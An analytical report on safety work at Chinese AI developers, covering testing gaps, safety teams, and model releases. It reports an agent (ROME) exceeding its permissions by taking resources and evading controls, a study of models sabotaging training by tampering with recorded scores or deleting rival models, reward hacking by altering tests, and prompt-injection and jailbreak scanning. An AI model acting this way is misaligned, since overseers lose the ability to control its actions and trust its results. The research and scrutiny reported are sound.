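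Reinforcement learning rewards results, and an agent with access to a command line will try many things along the way, some of them learned from text about hacking or mining. ROME's behaviour can be explained this way without supposing that it wanted money, and *Let It Flow* describes it as a side effect of this kind of training. For safety, the motive matters less than how far the agent got. Western developers build artificial tests to see whether a model would take resources or evade controls without permission. ROME did both outside any planned test, on a working company cloud.

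Alibaba responded by hardening the sandboxes and filtering its training data for safety, MEXC reports. Stronger sandboxes limit what an agent can reach, and data filtering is meant to make it less likely to misbehave. Neither measure detects new kinds of misbehavior, and the Future of Life Institute found no published plan from Alibaba for monitoring or controlling the models it uses internally. This gap is conspicuous because the first warning of the incident came from ordinary network security.

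Alibaba deserves credit for publishing the episode, since the story was embarrassing and China had no binding rule on frontier risks requiring it to do so. However, the team reported it in a technical paper about a training system, which came out in December 2025, more than two months before the press reports of March 2026. The institute probably did not count this paper among Alibaba's four, because it excludes work mainly about capabilities. Yet the paper's few paragraphs on the incident are more useful evidence about loss of control than a test of maths solutions.

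The institute's reviewers thought that Alibaba had "properly addressed" the incident, but an error in their evidence may have influenced them. Alibaba's entry on the evidence sheet includes five answers to the institute's company survey, which Alibaba never answered. The answers describe, among other measures, a tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours, an emergency drill in the past year, and a response plan with a named commander and a round-the-clock roster. They must be another company's, most likely Zhipu's, since Zhipu did respond to the survey and the institute praises its incident response elsewhere.

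### No published tests for dangerous capabilities

By early June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had looked for dangerous-capability evaluations of Qwen 3.5 Max, the Alibaba flagship it chose for its 2026 index, and found none. The table shows which developers in the index reported each kind of testing for their flagships.

| Kind of testing | Qwen 3.5 Max | Developers that reported it |
|---|---|---|
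| Biological and chemical weapons | None reported | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Cyberattacks | None reported | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Automated AI research | None reported | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Deception and hidden goals | None reported | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Manipulation of people | None reported | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI |
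| Outside testing before release | None reported | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Trials of how much the model helps people do harm | None reported | None |
| Independent review of the company's own tests | None reported | None |

The first six rows are signs of a particular weakness at Alibaba. On the last two, it is in the same position as the other companies. The institute also found no description of how Alibaba would draw out abilities that a model doesn't show by default, and no public reward for people who find ways around its safeguards.

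Some of these tests are expensive, but a published evaluation can be modest. For its report on Grok 4.1, xAI ran a handful of existing tests on biology, chemistry and hacking and compared the scores with those of other models. It ran no elaborate simulation and assigned no formal level of risk. Most of these tests need roughly the same effort as the maths and coding benchmarks that Alibaba already runs to advertise Qwen. A shortage of chips could explain why Alibaba has nothing like OpenAI's tests of attacks on 15 simulated networks, but it is a poor explanation for reporting no safety scores at all.

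The lack of published tests matters most for the open models, because Alibaba cannot recall them. They are less capable than Qwen 3.5 Max, which lowers the risk, but outsiders must test the models themselves to find out by how much.

### Secrecy or absence

Alibaba had not published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. It also did not answer the 35 questions the institute emailed in April about whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety teams. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not reply either. The institute gave Alibaba an overall grade of D−, which ranked it sixth of nine companies. It warns that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

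Alibaba signed a set of AI safety commitments published in 2024 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. Signatories promise to name a leader responsible for safety, set up teams to assess risks, strengthen their assessment of misuse in "frontier fields" and disclose what they do about safety. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers dismissed such pledges as "generic". Alibaba has not published its own document turning the commitments into specific tests and thresholds.

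Alibaba might do more safety work than it reveals. Chinese developers are used to dealing with regulators in private, and Alibaba also has a political reason to be careful. In October 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that Alibaba belonged on a list of companies that help the Chinese military. The next month the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused the company of supporting military operations against American targets, although the newspaper could not verify the accusation. Alibaba called the claims "completely false". It may therefore not want to publish evidence that its models are good at hacking.

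Employees are unlikely to disclose what the company does not. Alibaba has published no whistleblowing policy, and the Future of Life Institute notes that China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers, especially on AI safety. If Alibaba had a large secret testing programme, or had privately decided against one, outsiders might not hear of it for years.

But secrecy doesn't fit everything Alibaba has done. It disclosed the ROME incident, which was more embarrassing than most test results would be. The US put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, which is stronger pressure than Alibaba has faced, and Zhipu still answered the survey. A substantial research programme also tends to show up in published work, and four papers in 29 months is few for a company of Alibaba's size.

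Alibaba probably does some private testing for cyberattacks, because a cloud company has commercial reasons to know what an AI agent could do to its network, and ROME gave it another reason. A full programme on biological weapons and loss of control seems less likely, because there is little sign of one in Alibaba's papers, its documentation or its descriptions of its staff.

Lack of money explains little, whether Alibaba runs these tests in secret or not at all. If it runs them, it can evidently afford them. If it doesn't, it has also skipped cheap work, such as answering the survey, which a few employees could have done in days.

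## Safety work at ByteDance

ByteDance is the richest of the seven companies. Its department with "safety" in the name has about 1,000 staff, but nearly all of them seem to work on training data. The company did not announce a separate department for alignment and severe risks until October 2026, after years of large profits.

### The AI data and safety department

The news site 36Kr revealed the large department in August 2026, citing several independent sources. ByteDance had not responded to a request for comment, according to Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, an English version of the report. The department ranks alongside Douyin and Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models.

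The organisation grew out of a global data team that Fu Yue, one of TikTok's founding staff, set up in 2023 with about 100 people. The team first worked for overseas services such as TikTok and Dola, the foreign version of Doubao. Later it also bought training data for Seed's models and checked its quality. In June 2026 ByteDance began merging the team with its other data groups, which helps explain how it grew to around 1,000 people.

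The department reportedly supplies data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. Its staff set standards, find and buy data, generate synthetic data, and clean and evaluate the results. ByteDance needs a lot of this work partly because it has decided not to train on the outputs of rival models.

More than 1,000 people helped evaluate data for Seedance, ByteDance's video generator, according to Cheng, and each engineer working on the model's algorithms often had more than ten data staff in support. This evaluation helps improve the videos and does not measure dangerous capabilities, so it is not safety work. The Seedance figure is also as large as the whole department, so the two numbers must overlap or include people from elsewhere in ByteDance, and they can't be added together.

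The department's head, Wang Yinglei (Adam Wang), previously ran platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok. Platform responsibility on a video app mostly means deciding what users may post and enforcing the rules, which is product safety. Live streaming was one of TikTok's biggest sources of revenue. Wang's career suggests that ByteDance wanted someone who could run a very large operation, but not that it wanted a specialist in severe AI risks.

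Sources translate the department's name differently. Cheng calls it "data and security", while TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, calls it "data and safety". The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either security or safety. Alongside product managers, engineers, buyers and quality controllers, the original global data team included some security and compliance staff. But the security and compliance staff might check whether ByteDance may lawfully use a dataset, or keep it from leaking, rather than work on frontier safety.

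None of the department's reported tasks is frontier-safety work, so probably almost none of its 1,000 staff do such work. Counting all of them would give ByteDance a safety team nearly as large as Zhipu's entire workforce. ByteDance also requires a return-on-investment calculation for each data project, and it would be hard to show a return on testing whether a model gives users help with nerve agents.

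### What the safety jobs involved

Job advertisements give a better idea of what ByteDance's safety staff did before October 2026. Two undated ones, ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst* and a copy of *Model Red-teaming Analyst* on Outscal's job board, are for positions in Seed's "LLM Global Data Team". This is probably the team that Fu Yue founded or a closely related one. If so, the data department did inherit a few people who test models for safety.

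The other two are for Seed's Responsible AI team, a research group. ByteDance's *Research Scientist* is for a permanent post in San Jose, California, and its *PhD Intern, Responsible AI* (2026), from May, is for an internship at $60 an hour.

| Position | Main tasks or background required | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety analyst | Design safety evaluations, analyse the results, recommend changes to models and products | Mostly product safety |
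| Red-teaming analyst | Plan attacks on models that handle text, images and video, often with outside testers; find out how the models fail | Mostly product safety, with room for frontier safety |
| Research scientist | Make models and agents more reliable, safe and trustworthy; contribute to products | Mixed |
| PhD intern | Background in model training, interpretability, agents, reinforcement learning or safety | Mixed, with the most overlap with frontier safety |

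ByteDance warned applicants for both analyst posts that they might see hate speech, self-harm, violence and material involving child safety, which is the kind of content that moderators deal with. This suggests that the analysts spend most of their time on such content. Their tasks still sound broad enough to include severe harms. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and a red team could try to get instructions for making a virus out of a model. ByteDance also said its list was not complete, so the warning doesn't rule out work on weapons.

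The qualifications ByteDance listed support the same conclusion. For the safety analyst, it would accept a degree in journalism, law, international relations or regional studies as well as computer science. It did not ask for knowledge of biology or chemistry, or for hacking experience. For the red-teaming post, awareness of frontier models' safety problems was preferred but not required. People with these qualifications could judge whether a chatbot's answer about suicide is acceptable, but they would need experts' help to judge whether its advice on growing a pathogen would work. The red-teaming analyst was supposed to work with academics and outside testers, so ByteDance may have brought in such experts for particular projects.

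The Responsible AI team was closer to frontier safety. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, could one day help researchers detect a model that is hiding its goals. Research on agent safety could help prevent incidents like the one with Alibaba's ROME. But an intern needed a background in only one of the listed fields, some of which, such as model training and reinforcement learning, are ordinary capabilities research. The research scientist role required no safety experience. ByteDance preferred people with influential papers on language models or success in programming contests, as any team building models would.

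ByteDance seems to have had a real safety research group by May 2026, but the group's size is unknown, as is the share of its time that went to product work. ByteDance's papers are also harder to compare with other companies' than Alibaba's are. The Future of Life Institute counted four papers for Alibaba but has no count for ByteDance, which was not among the nine developers in its 2026 index.

### The Alignment & Preparedness department

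On 13 October 2026 the Shanghai newspaper The Paper reported on an internal email announcing a new department inside Seed. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) calls the department Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin runs it and reports to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The whole Responsible AI team moved into it, along with some people from Seed's Chat team.

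The department will specify how models should behave, train them to follow those specifications, evaluate their safety, build protective systems and monitor risks. Its remit explicitly includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and work on these is clearly frontier-safety work. The remit also includes keeping AI agents to what humans intend and what users have authorised.

The department's work on agents will probably mix product security with frontier safety. *字节Seed单设安全部门*, Zheng's (郑) analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how a malicious instruction hidden in a web page or email could make an agent misuse its access to files and tools. Preventing that is ordinary product security for a company that sells agents. An agent that exceeds its permissions without any attacker, as ROME did, is a small case of loss of control. The same permission system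 may help with both problems, so even ByteDance might struggle to say how much of the department's budget goes to frontier safety.

A day after The Paper's report, Seed advertised worldwide for ten researchers to join the department. On its recruitment page, ByteDance Seed invites them to advance "model capabilities and safety in tandem". According to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026), the posts are in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The research will cover safety training at each stage of a model's development, automated searches for vulnerabilities, tools to monitor and explain what models do, and test environments for agents. This programme is much more technical than the one in the analysts' advertisements, and most of it is frontier-safety work or could easily become so.

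Ten people is a small number for ByteDance, though the department also includes an undisclosed number of transferred staff. At five times Zhipu's average pay, ten researchers would cost about 63 million yuan a year, or roughly $9 million. ByteDance made that much profit about every two hours in the first half of 2026, if The Information's figures are right. By the start of the year, it had already set aside at least $10 million for data to train models that write code and models that simulate the physical world.

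Seed's promise about chips could matter more than the salaries. Seed said the department would get computing capacity and research resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models. This probably means a comparable amount per researcher, so a small department would receive a small share of the total. A comparable amount for the department as a whole would mean a very large safety programme, which is much less plausible. Even the per-researcher amount would remove a common complaint among safety researchers, that they have to wait for chips while others train the next model.

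The Paper called Seed the first frontier lab in China with a standalone safety and alignment department. Alibaba also has safety staff in its Qwen team, so the distinction is about how the labs are organised. Yang (杨) (2026) reports in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* that most Chinese labs had until then treated safety and alignment as part of company-wide compliance. A compliance office checks a model against the binding rules, none of which covers biological weapons. A department inside the lab could make a practical difference because it can look for dangers that regulators haven't asked about and change the model's training when it finds one.

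It is unknown whether the department can stop a release. Zheng points out that ByteDance has not disclosed whether the department will take part in release reviews, or whether it may demand more tests or suspend a feature. The company also has not published thresholds like those in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. If the department cannot stop a release, ByteDance could release a model even after the department finds a serious problem in it.

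### Why ByteDance acted when it did

The timing fits poorly with the idea that money is the main limit. Seed dates from 2023, and ByteDance could have paid for this department in any year since, but it waited until 2026, when its profits were falling. In support of the strong version, one of the giants did eventually commit to a substantial programme, and few startups could promise a safety team as many chips.

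ByteDance's models had changed more than its finances. In June 2026 ByteDance released Seed2.1, which can work through long tasks using files, software tools and other people's systems. Seed told potential recruits that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale. Zheng makes a similar commercial argument, that users who let a chatbot write a paragraph may not let it into a company's internal systems, and that business customers want clear permissions and a record of what the agent did.

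In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other government bodies also issued a policy document on agents. It gives users the final say over an agent's decisions, forbids agents to go beyond what users have authorised, and calls for attack detection and third-party testing. Much of the new department's work on agents would help ByteDance meet these demands. But none of the provisions that Zheng lists concerns weapons, so that part of the department's remit looks voluntary.

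### Safety in Seed's model documents

The new department inherits models that ByteDance has documented at length, with an emphasis on their capabilities. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) sets out four areas for tracking the model's progress on complex work, none of them safety: scientific discovery, coding, learning from context and real-world tasks. Seed ran the model on 74 public benchmarks for images and video alone. Running a few existing safety tests, like the ones xAI ran, would cost little by comparison.

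ByteDance Seed acknowledges that Seed2.0 is considerably behind Anthropic's Claude at coding and behind Google's Gemini in specialised knowledge. But Claude and Gemini have safeguards designed to prevent their use for weapons and cyberattacks, so a somewhat weaker model could be more useful to an attacker if it answers questions that they refuse. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument for testing weaker models less, which is that anyone who wants dangerous help could get better help elsewhere.

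ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026), the post announcing the next generation, gives results for office work, coding, video and scientific problems, but none for safety or dangerous capabilities. This is weak evidence about what ByteDance tested, because a release post is partly an advertisement and developers usually put safety results in a longer document. The post does show what the company thought customers wanted to know in June, four months before the company described safety as a core capability.

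The post describes a programme relevant to concerns about loss of control, called "Seed for Seed", in which Seed2.1 helps to develop ByteDance's own models. It works on evaluation systems, diagnoses weaknesses, generates training data, improves the software for reinforcement learning, and implements and tests methods from new research papers. Some of these tasks last for hours and others for dozens of days, and several agents may share the work. ByteDance Seed lists "enabling autonomous research" among its future aims.

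Western developers test for this ability because a model that speeds up its own development could improve faster than people can check it. ByteDance describes the ability as an efficiency gain. Its post does not specify what the agents may access or who reviews their changes. These details matter because an agent that helps build the evaluations could introduce a mistake that makes later models look better or safer than they are. ROME caused trouble at Alibaba from inside a training sandbox, while Seed2.1 works on the training system itself.

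### What outsiders cannot see

ByteDance has released some models openly, such as Seed-OSS, but it offers Seed2.1 through the Doubao app and its cloud service, Volcano Engine. Outsiders can send Seed2.1 questions and record the answers, but they cannot study its inner workings or retrain it to remove its refusals and find out what it can do. When they get a refusal, they may not be able to tell whether it came from the model or a separate filter. ByteDance can also change either one at any time, so a test result may soon be out of date.

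Only the company can see most of the safety work on a closed model, including tests before release, monitoring for misuse, decisions to ban accounts and rules for agents that work inside the lab. ByteDance could be doing a good deal of this for Doubao, which had 382 million active users in June 2026, according to QuestMobile figures cited by Zheng. Much of it would be product safety, given what those users mostly want from a chatbot, but monitoring for fraud could also catch someone who keeps asking about explosives.

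ByteDance can withdraw or filter a closed model after release, so a smaller published testing programme would be easier to defend there than at a company that releases the weights of its best models.

But a company can keep a model closed and still publish its safety results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do this with their flagship models, publishing long accounts of what they tested. ByteDance could publish the scores and leave out the dangerous details. Seed now plans to work openly with outside researchers and evaluators, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). How much that reveals will depend on whether the evaluators are allowed to test a version of the model without refusals and to publish what they find.

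## Safety work at Tencent and Baidu

Tencent set up an AI security laboratory in 2019, and in November 2026 it released a flagship model after filtering hacking techniques out of the training data. The only safety content in Baidu's long report on its flagship, ERNIE 5.0, is a few words about data and one test score. Like ByteDance, neither company was among the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, so there is no count of their safety papers to compare with Alibaba's four.

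### Zhuque Lab and its scanner

Zhuque Lab is part of Tencent's Security Platform Department. It studies attacks on language models and agents, the use of AI in security work, and ways to detect AI-generated text and images. Its researchers have helped Nvidia, Google and Microsoft fix serious flaws in their software. The lab does not give its headcount in its description of itself.

Tencent's main public safety tool is AI-Infra-Guard, a free scanner for AI agents. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into four layers and checks each one differently.

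| Layer | Example of a flaw | How the scanner looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server that strangers can use without a password | Compares the software with more than 1,400 rules about known flaws |
| Tools | A plugin whose description steers the agent towards harmful actions | A language model reads the plugin's code and description |
| Agent behaviour | An agent that an outsider can talk into revealing passwords | A language model plays the attacker over several turns of conversation |
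| Model | A model that gives weapons instructions when the request is disguised | Tries at least 26 attack techniques on 16 sets of requests, and another model judges the answers |

Most of this work protects whoever runs the agent. An intruder on an open model server can use its expensive chips, steal or corrupt the model, and sometimes run any code. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Time for an AI Health Check* (2025) promotes the scanner as a way to find such weaknesses before attackers do.

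Demand for this kind of work grew in 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China. *AI Safety in China* describes several official warnings about it, including one in March about malicious plugins and instructions hidden in web pages. An industry alliance then began security tests aimed at cloud providers such as Tencent. Tencent built its scanner before these warnings, but a cloud company would have good reasons to maintain such a tool even if nobody there worried about severe AI risks.

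### Why a secure system can still run a dangerous model

Infrastructure security protects an AI system from attackers. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for harm that the model could do, or help a user do, while the system works as its owner intended. A model kept on servers that no intruder can enter might still help a paying customer make a nerve agent. A weak model on an unprotected server is a security problem for its owner but poses little danger to the public.

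Ordinary security work overlaps with frontier-safety work. Thieves who copy a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so protection against theft becomes more important as models become more dangerous. Ordinary security can also catch an agent that misbehaves, as Alibaba's firewall did with ROME, but developers can't use it to find out in advance whether an agent will misbehave.

The scanner's tests of the model layer come closest to frontier safety, but they measure how often an attacker gets past a model's refusals, not how useful the answers are. The judging model may count a recipe as a successful attack even if a chemist could see that it wouldn't work. A low attack success rate is also weak evidence about what the model knows, because the model may refuse to share it.

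AI-Infra-Guard is therefore mostly a product-safety tool. Its jailbreak tests could contribute to frontier-safety work if Tencent published results on whether its own models can be jailbroken into helping with weapons or serious cyberattacks. *Securing the AI Agent* explains how the scanner works but has no chapter on results for Tencent's models.

### A study of models that sabotage their own training

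Three researchers from WeChat AI, a group inside Tencent, helped write *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which is much closer to frontier safety. The paper, led by researchers at Tsinghua University, studies whether a model might do harm during training, before its release.

The researchers gave models ordinary programming problems, ran the models' code, and rewarded solutions that worked. They also added a background story to the instructions. For example, the model might read that a file recorded its performance and that its developers could abandon it if it did badly. The researchers then checked whether the model's code did anything harmful besides solving the problem, such as raising the recorded score or deleting a rival model.

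They wrote 108 sets of instructions. A third told the model to do something harmful, a third only hinted at it, and a third gave the background and left the model to decide. The table shows, for four of the models they tested, how often the instructions led to at least one harmful act, averaged over ten kinds of harm.

| Model | Told to do harm | Given a hint | Given only background |
|---|---|---|---|
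| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.7% | 49.4% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 33.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning before it answers | 20.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The last column matters most for loss of control, because nobody had suggested the harmful act. The rates look alarming partly because a single harmful act at any point in training counted. The models were also small and the stories artificial. The same Qwen model was far less likely to do harm when it reasoned first, so the Llama result is a poor guide to how a modern flagship model would behave.

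Zhang and colleagues ran the reasoning models only once because of the computing required, which they put at around 750 GPU-hours. Even at $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost less than $4,000. Tencent, whose employees helped write the paper, could easily have paid for more, so perhaps the university supplied the chips.

None of the eight models tested was Tencent's, and WeChat AI is not the team that builds Hunyuan. A search of a large preprint server found no safety papers by the Hunyuan team. The search could easily have missed papers whose authors list only "Tencent" as their employer, and it couldn't detect private research. At most, it suggests that safety is not a prominent part of the team's published work.

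The way Tencent organises its AI work suggests the same thing. In December 2025 it created departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and data-computing platforms, and hired the researcher Yao Shunyu as chief AI scientist, according to 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] 텐센트, 차세대 AI 모델 'Hy3' 정식 공개…코딩·에이전트 성능 강화*, a Korean news report. Judging by their names, none of the three is a safety department, though safety staff may work in them or in the older security labs.

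### What Tencent left out of Hy4

Tencent now calls its Hunyuan models "Hy". To reduce the risk of severe misuse of its newest flagship, Hy4, the company removed training material on developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), reverse engineering and penetration testing, and limited the cybersecurity data to "defensive" content, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data amid hacking* (2026). Chang (2026), in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*, reports that these limits were also meant to reduce the risk of harmful biological research. It is hard to see how removing hacking material would do that, so Tencent may have taken separate measures for biology.

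Filtering training data suits a model with open weights, because teaching the model a subject that its developers left out takes more effort than training away its refusals. Tencent released Hy4's weights on 20 November under a licence that lets anyone alter the model, along with resources for retraining it, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026).

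But much of the filtered material is public, so a determined group could add it back. Hy4 can also program well and operate a computer by itself, both of which are useful for hacking. To measure the effect of the filtering, Tencent would have to test Hy4 on realistic attacks, ideally alongside a version trained on the filtered material.

In its 4 November launch announcement, Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards, the documents in which developers usually report safety tests. Tencent released a "safety evaluation card" with the weights 16 days later. TechNode mentions the card but gives no scores from it. Such a card could report expert trials on weapons or only a refusal rate, so its existence doesn't establish that Tencent ran dangerous-capability evaluations.

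Tencent has shown that it can organise expert testing. It had 213 finance professionals, 153 of them from outside institutions, judge Hy4 and its rivals blind on 579 finance tasks. Biologists who know about dangerous pathogens are harder to find than finance professionals, but Tencent could easily afford a small expert panel like Anthropic's.

Hy4 also raises the risk of AI improving itself, which has little to do with hacking or biology. Tencent reports that the preview version of Hy4 helped improve its own training methods, data strategies and evaluation systems. It proposed changes, ran experiments and used the results in the next round. The company calls this an early "recursive self-improvement loop", and the finished model continues the programme. ByteDance has a similar project called "Seed for Seed".

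A model with this access could do some of the things that *The Missing Half* warns about, such as altering a recorded score or the code that determines whether a test is passed. Tencent employees have studied this danger, and the company has a model that works in conditions where it could arise. Tencent said its safeguards focus mainly on cybersecurity and biosafety, neither of which covers a model that tampers with its own evaluation.

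### Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 report

*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), by Baidu's ERNIE Team, describes a model with about a trillion parameters that handles text, images, audio and video. Its contents list has chapters on architecture, training, infrastructure and evaluation, but none on safety. The chapter on training data says that filters removed "low-quality and unsafe content" but doesn't define "unsafe".

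The one safety score, in a table of audio results, is ERNIE 5.0's 99.23% on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that is part of a test for voice assistants. That is about four failures. The score is weak evidence of safety because almost every model does well on AdvBench. The other companies' models in the table scored between 98.46% and 100%, and Baidu's model had already reached 98.65% before the later training stages that teach a chatbot how to respond to users.

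Baidu tested the finished model on 21 language benchmarks, which covered knowledge, mathematics, coding, the use of software tools and similar skills, but not safety.

The report's main technical contribution is "elastic training". During one training run, Baidu sometimes switched off some of the model's layers or experts (specialised parts that handle different inputs). Developers can then cut smaller models out of the large one without training each from scratch. One smaller version kept nearly all of the large model's performance with 35.8% of its parameters.

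This saves a lot of computing power, but it complicates safety testing. A smaller version might lack some of the parts that help the full model refuse a request, so testing the full model wouldn't show whether the smaller versions are safe. The ERNIE Team measured how much ability the smaller versions kept. Repeating the experiment with harmful requests would make a cheap and useful safety paper.

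*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* also examines which experts the model uses for different tasks. This analysis resembles interpretability research, but its purpose is to understand and improve the model's design, not to detect hidden goals or dangerous knowledge.

Baidu has made broader statements about ethics. Its founder, Robin Li, said in 2018 that the highest principle of AI was to be safe and controllable. This principle doesn't commit the company to running any particular test, or to holding back a model that fails one.

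### Is Baidu's smaller budget the reason?

Baidu has much less money than Tencent, so if money explains safety work, Baidu should do less of it. The documents for the two companies' flagship models seem to fit this prediction. Tencent describes a safeguard against cyberattacks and published a safety card, while Baidu reported one score on an easy test.

However, Baidu's report dates from February 2026 and Hy4 from November, and Tencent's documents looked much like Baidu's until shortly before Hy4's release. The contents list of *Hy4 preview*, Tencent's model card for the earlier version, includes benchmarks and known limitations but no section on safety. Tencent was already very rich when it released the preview, so a lack of money can't explain why the safety card came only with the final model.

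Outside pressure is a more likely reason for the change. Reuters connects Hy4's release with a series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world, and notes that Moonshot had limited the hacking abilities of its newest model a month earlier. A fairer comparison with Baidu would use an ERNIE model from the same autumn as Hy4.

Tencent's security lab also gives little support to the economic explanation. Tencent runs a messaging app, online games and a cloud business, which make it an obvious target for hackers, so it would need a large security staff whatever it thought about frontier AI. Baidu's report leaves out existing tests on biology and hacking, though the company is still rich enough to run them.

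There is less evidence about Baidu's safety research as a whole. Concordia AI named a dozen recent Chinese safety papers in its spring 2026 newsletter. It credited Tencent once, for *The Missing Half*, and didn't mention Baidu. But the list was a small selection, and it shortened some groups of institutions to "et al.", so Baidu researchers could have contributed to a listed paper without the company being named.

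The ERNIE report doesn't describe any tests for weapons or hacking, but Baidu could have run them privately. The report also leaves out the legally required security assessment, so leaving a test out doesn't mean Baidu didn't run it. Regulators check the required assessment, but outsiders can't confirm whether Baidu ran any other tests.

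## Safety work at Zhipu

Zhipu answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, which the other two Chinese companies in the index did not answer. It reported having a small product safety team, and the institute found no Zhipu papers on extreme risks. In August 2026, Zhipu withheld the weights of a model, GLM-5.3, and publicly gave the model's hacking ability as the reason, a first for a Chinese developer.

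### What Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute

The answers below are Zhipu's own statements from spring 2026, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

| Subject | Zhipu's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety team | A "Safety Center" with "10+" technical FTEs (full-time researchers and engineers, or the equivalent in part-time staff) |
| The team's work | Immediate product safety, including jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and online controls |
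| Models used inside the company | Formal rules on situational awareness, scheming, AI research and cyber offence, less strict than the rules for public release |
| Monitoring of internal use | Keeps all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity, and edits or replaces suspicious outputs |
| Unacceptable risk found in testing | Written policy to inform a regulator promptly |
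| Emergencies | Tested ability to roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours; at least one live drill in the past year |
| Controlling advanced AI | Has an internal plan, not published |
| Safety framework | None published |

The Future of Life Institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Zhipu listed only product safety. Employing ten people at Zhipu's average pay would cost about 12.5 million yuan a year, or 0.4% of its 2025 research budget.

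The rules for internal use are closer to frontier safety. They require tests for situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. They also require tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. If Zhipu follows these rules, either the Safety Center does more than Zhipu listed or another team does the testing.

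But the question was multiple choice, so Zhipu only had to pick a ready-made sentence that named all four risks and did not have to describe any tests. Its answer is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do. Zhipu did not tick another option, which was that the company limits which employees may use versions of a model without trained refusals. This may be because Zhipu does not make such versions, or because it lets staff use them freely.

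Zhipu also appears to have reported a demanding test in which a developer trains a copy of its model to do something dangerous, then measures how good it becomes. This test is especially useful for open-weight models, because an attacker could do the same training. The survey listed biological, chemical and cyber risks among the possible subjects, but the respondent ticked only deception and autonomy. If that was Zhipu's answer, the company had done some real frontier-safety work by the spring, but had not applied this test to hacking, the ability that surprised it a few months later.

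The emergency measures suit a model that Zhipu runs on its own servers. The company can replace a faulty version there within hours, but a rollback does not change copies that other people have downloaded.

Zhipu said it had not published its plan for advanced AI because the field was developing rapidly and many uncertainties remained about the solutions. Western developers face the same uncertainties and still publish frameworks, which they revise as they learn more. Publishing a plan it has already written would cost Zhipu almost nothing, although the plan may be too thin to show to outsiders. The institute's reviewers wanted more than publication, and described reliance on government guidance as "complete passivity" about extreme risks.

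### Safety research without safety papers

The institute counted no Zhipu papers relevant to extreme risks between 2023 and the end of May 2026, compared with four from Alibaba. Both counts come from the institute's own search and could be too low. Some Zhipu researchers may also publish safety work under Tsinghua University's name.

Zhipu did some alignment-related research while developing GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Zhipu studied the model's attempts at reward hacking during training, which means earning a good mark without properly doing the task. For example, a model might change a test so that faulty code passes. The risk was considerable because Zhipu used AI agents to build many of the training tasks and a separate AI grader to mark the results.

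Zhipu built each grader without showing it the reference solution. It then gave the grader one correct solution and one that was untouched or unfinished, and counted its verdicts only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. This sensible check bears on whether a model does what its developers intend. Zhipu also had a commercial reason for it, because a model that learns to fool its grader becomes a worse programmer.

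### The announcement of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both models have the same base, and all the improvement came from further training. The company had let the model practise finding software flaws in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Zhipu calls the model's hacking ability "emergent", but it had deliberately trained the model to find flaws. The model then improved unexpectedly much at the next step, writing exploits.

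The scores come from *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu's model card.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger known flaws in real software | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Develop attacks on real flaws | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym | Complete attack tasks within six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

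Several press reports give the Anthropic scores to Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5.

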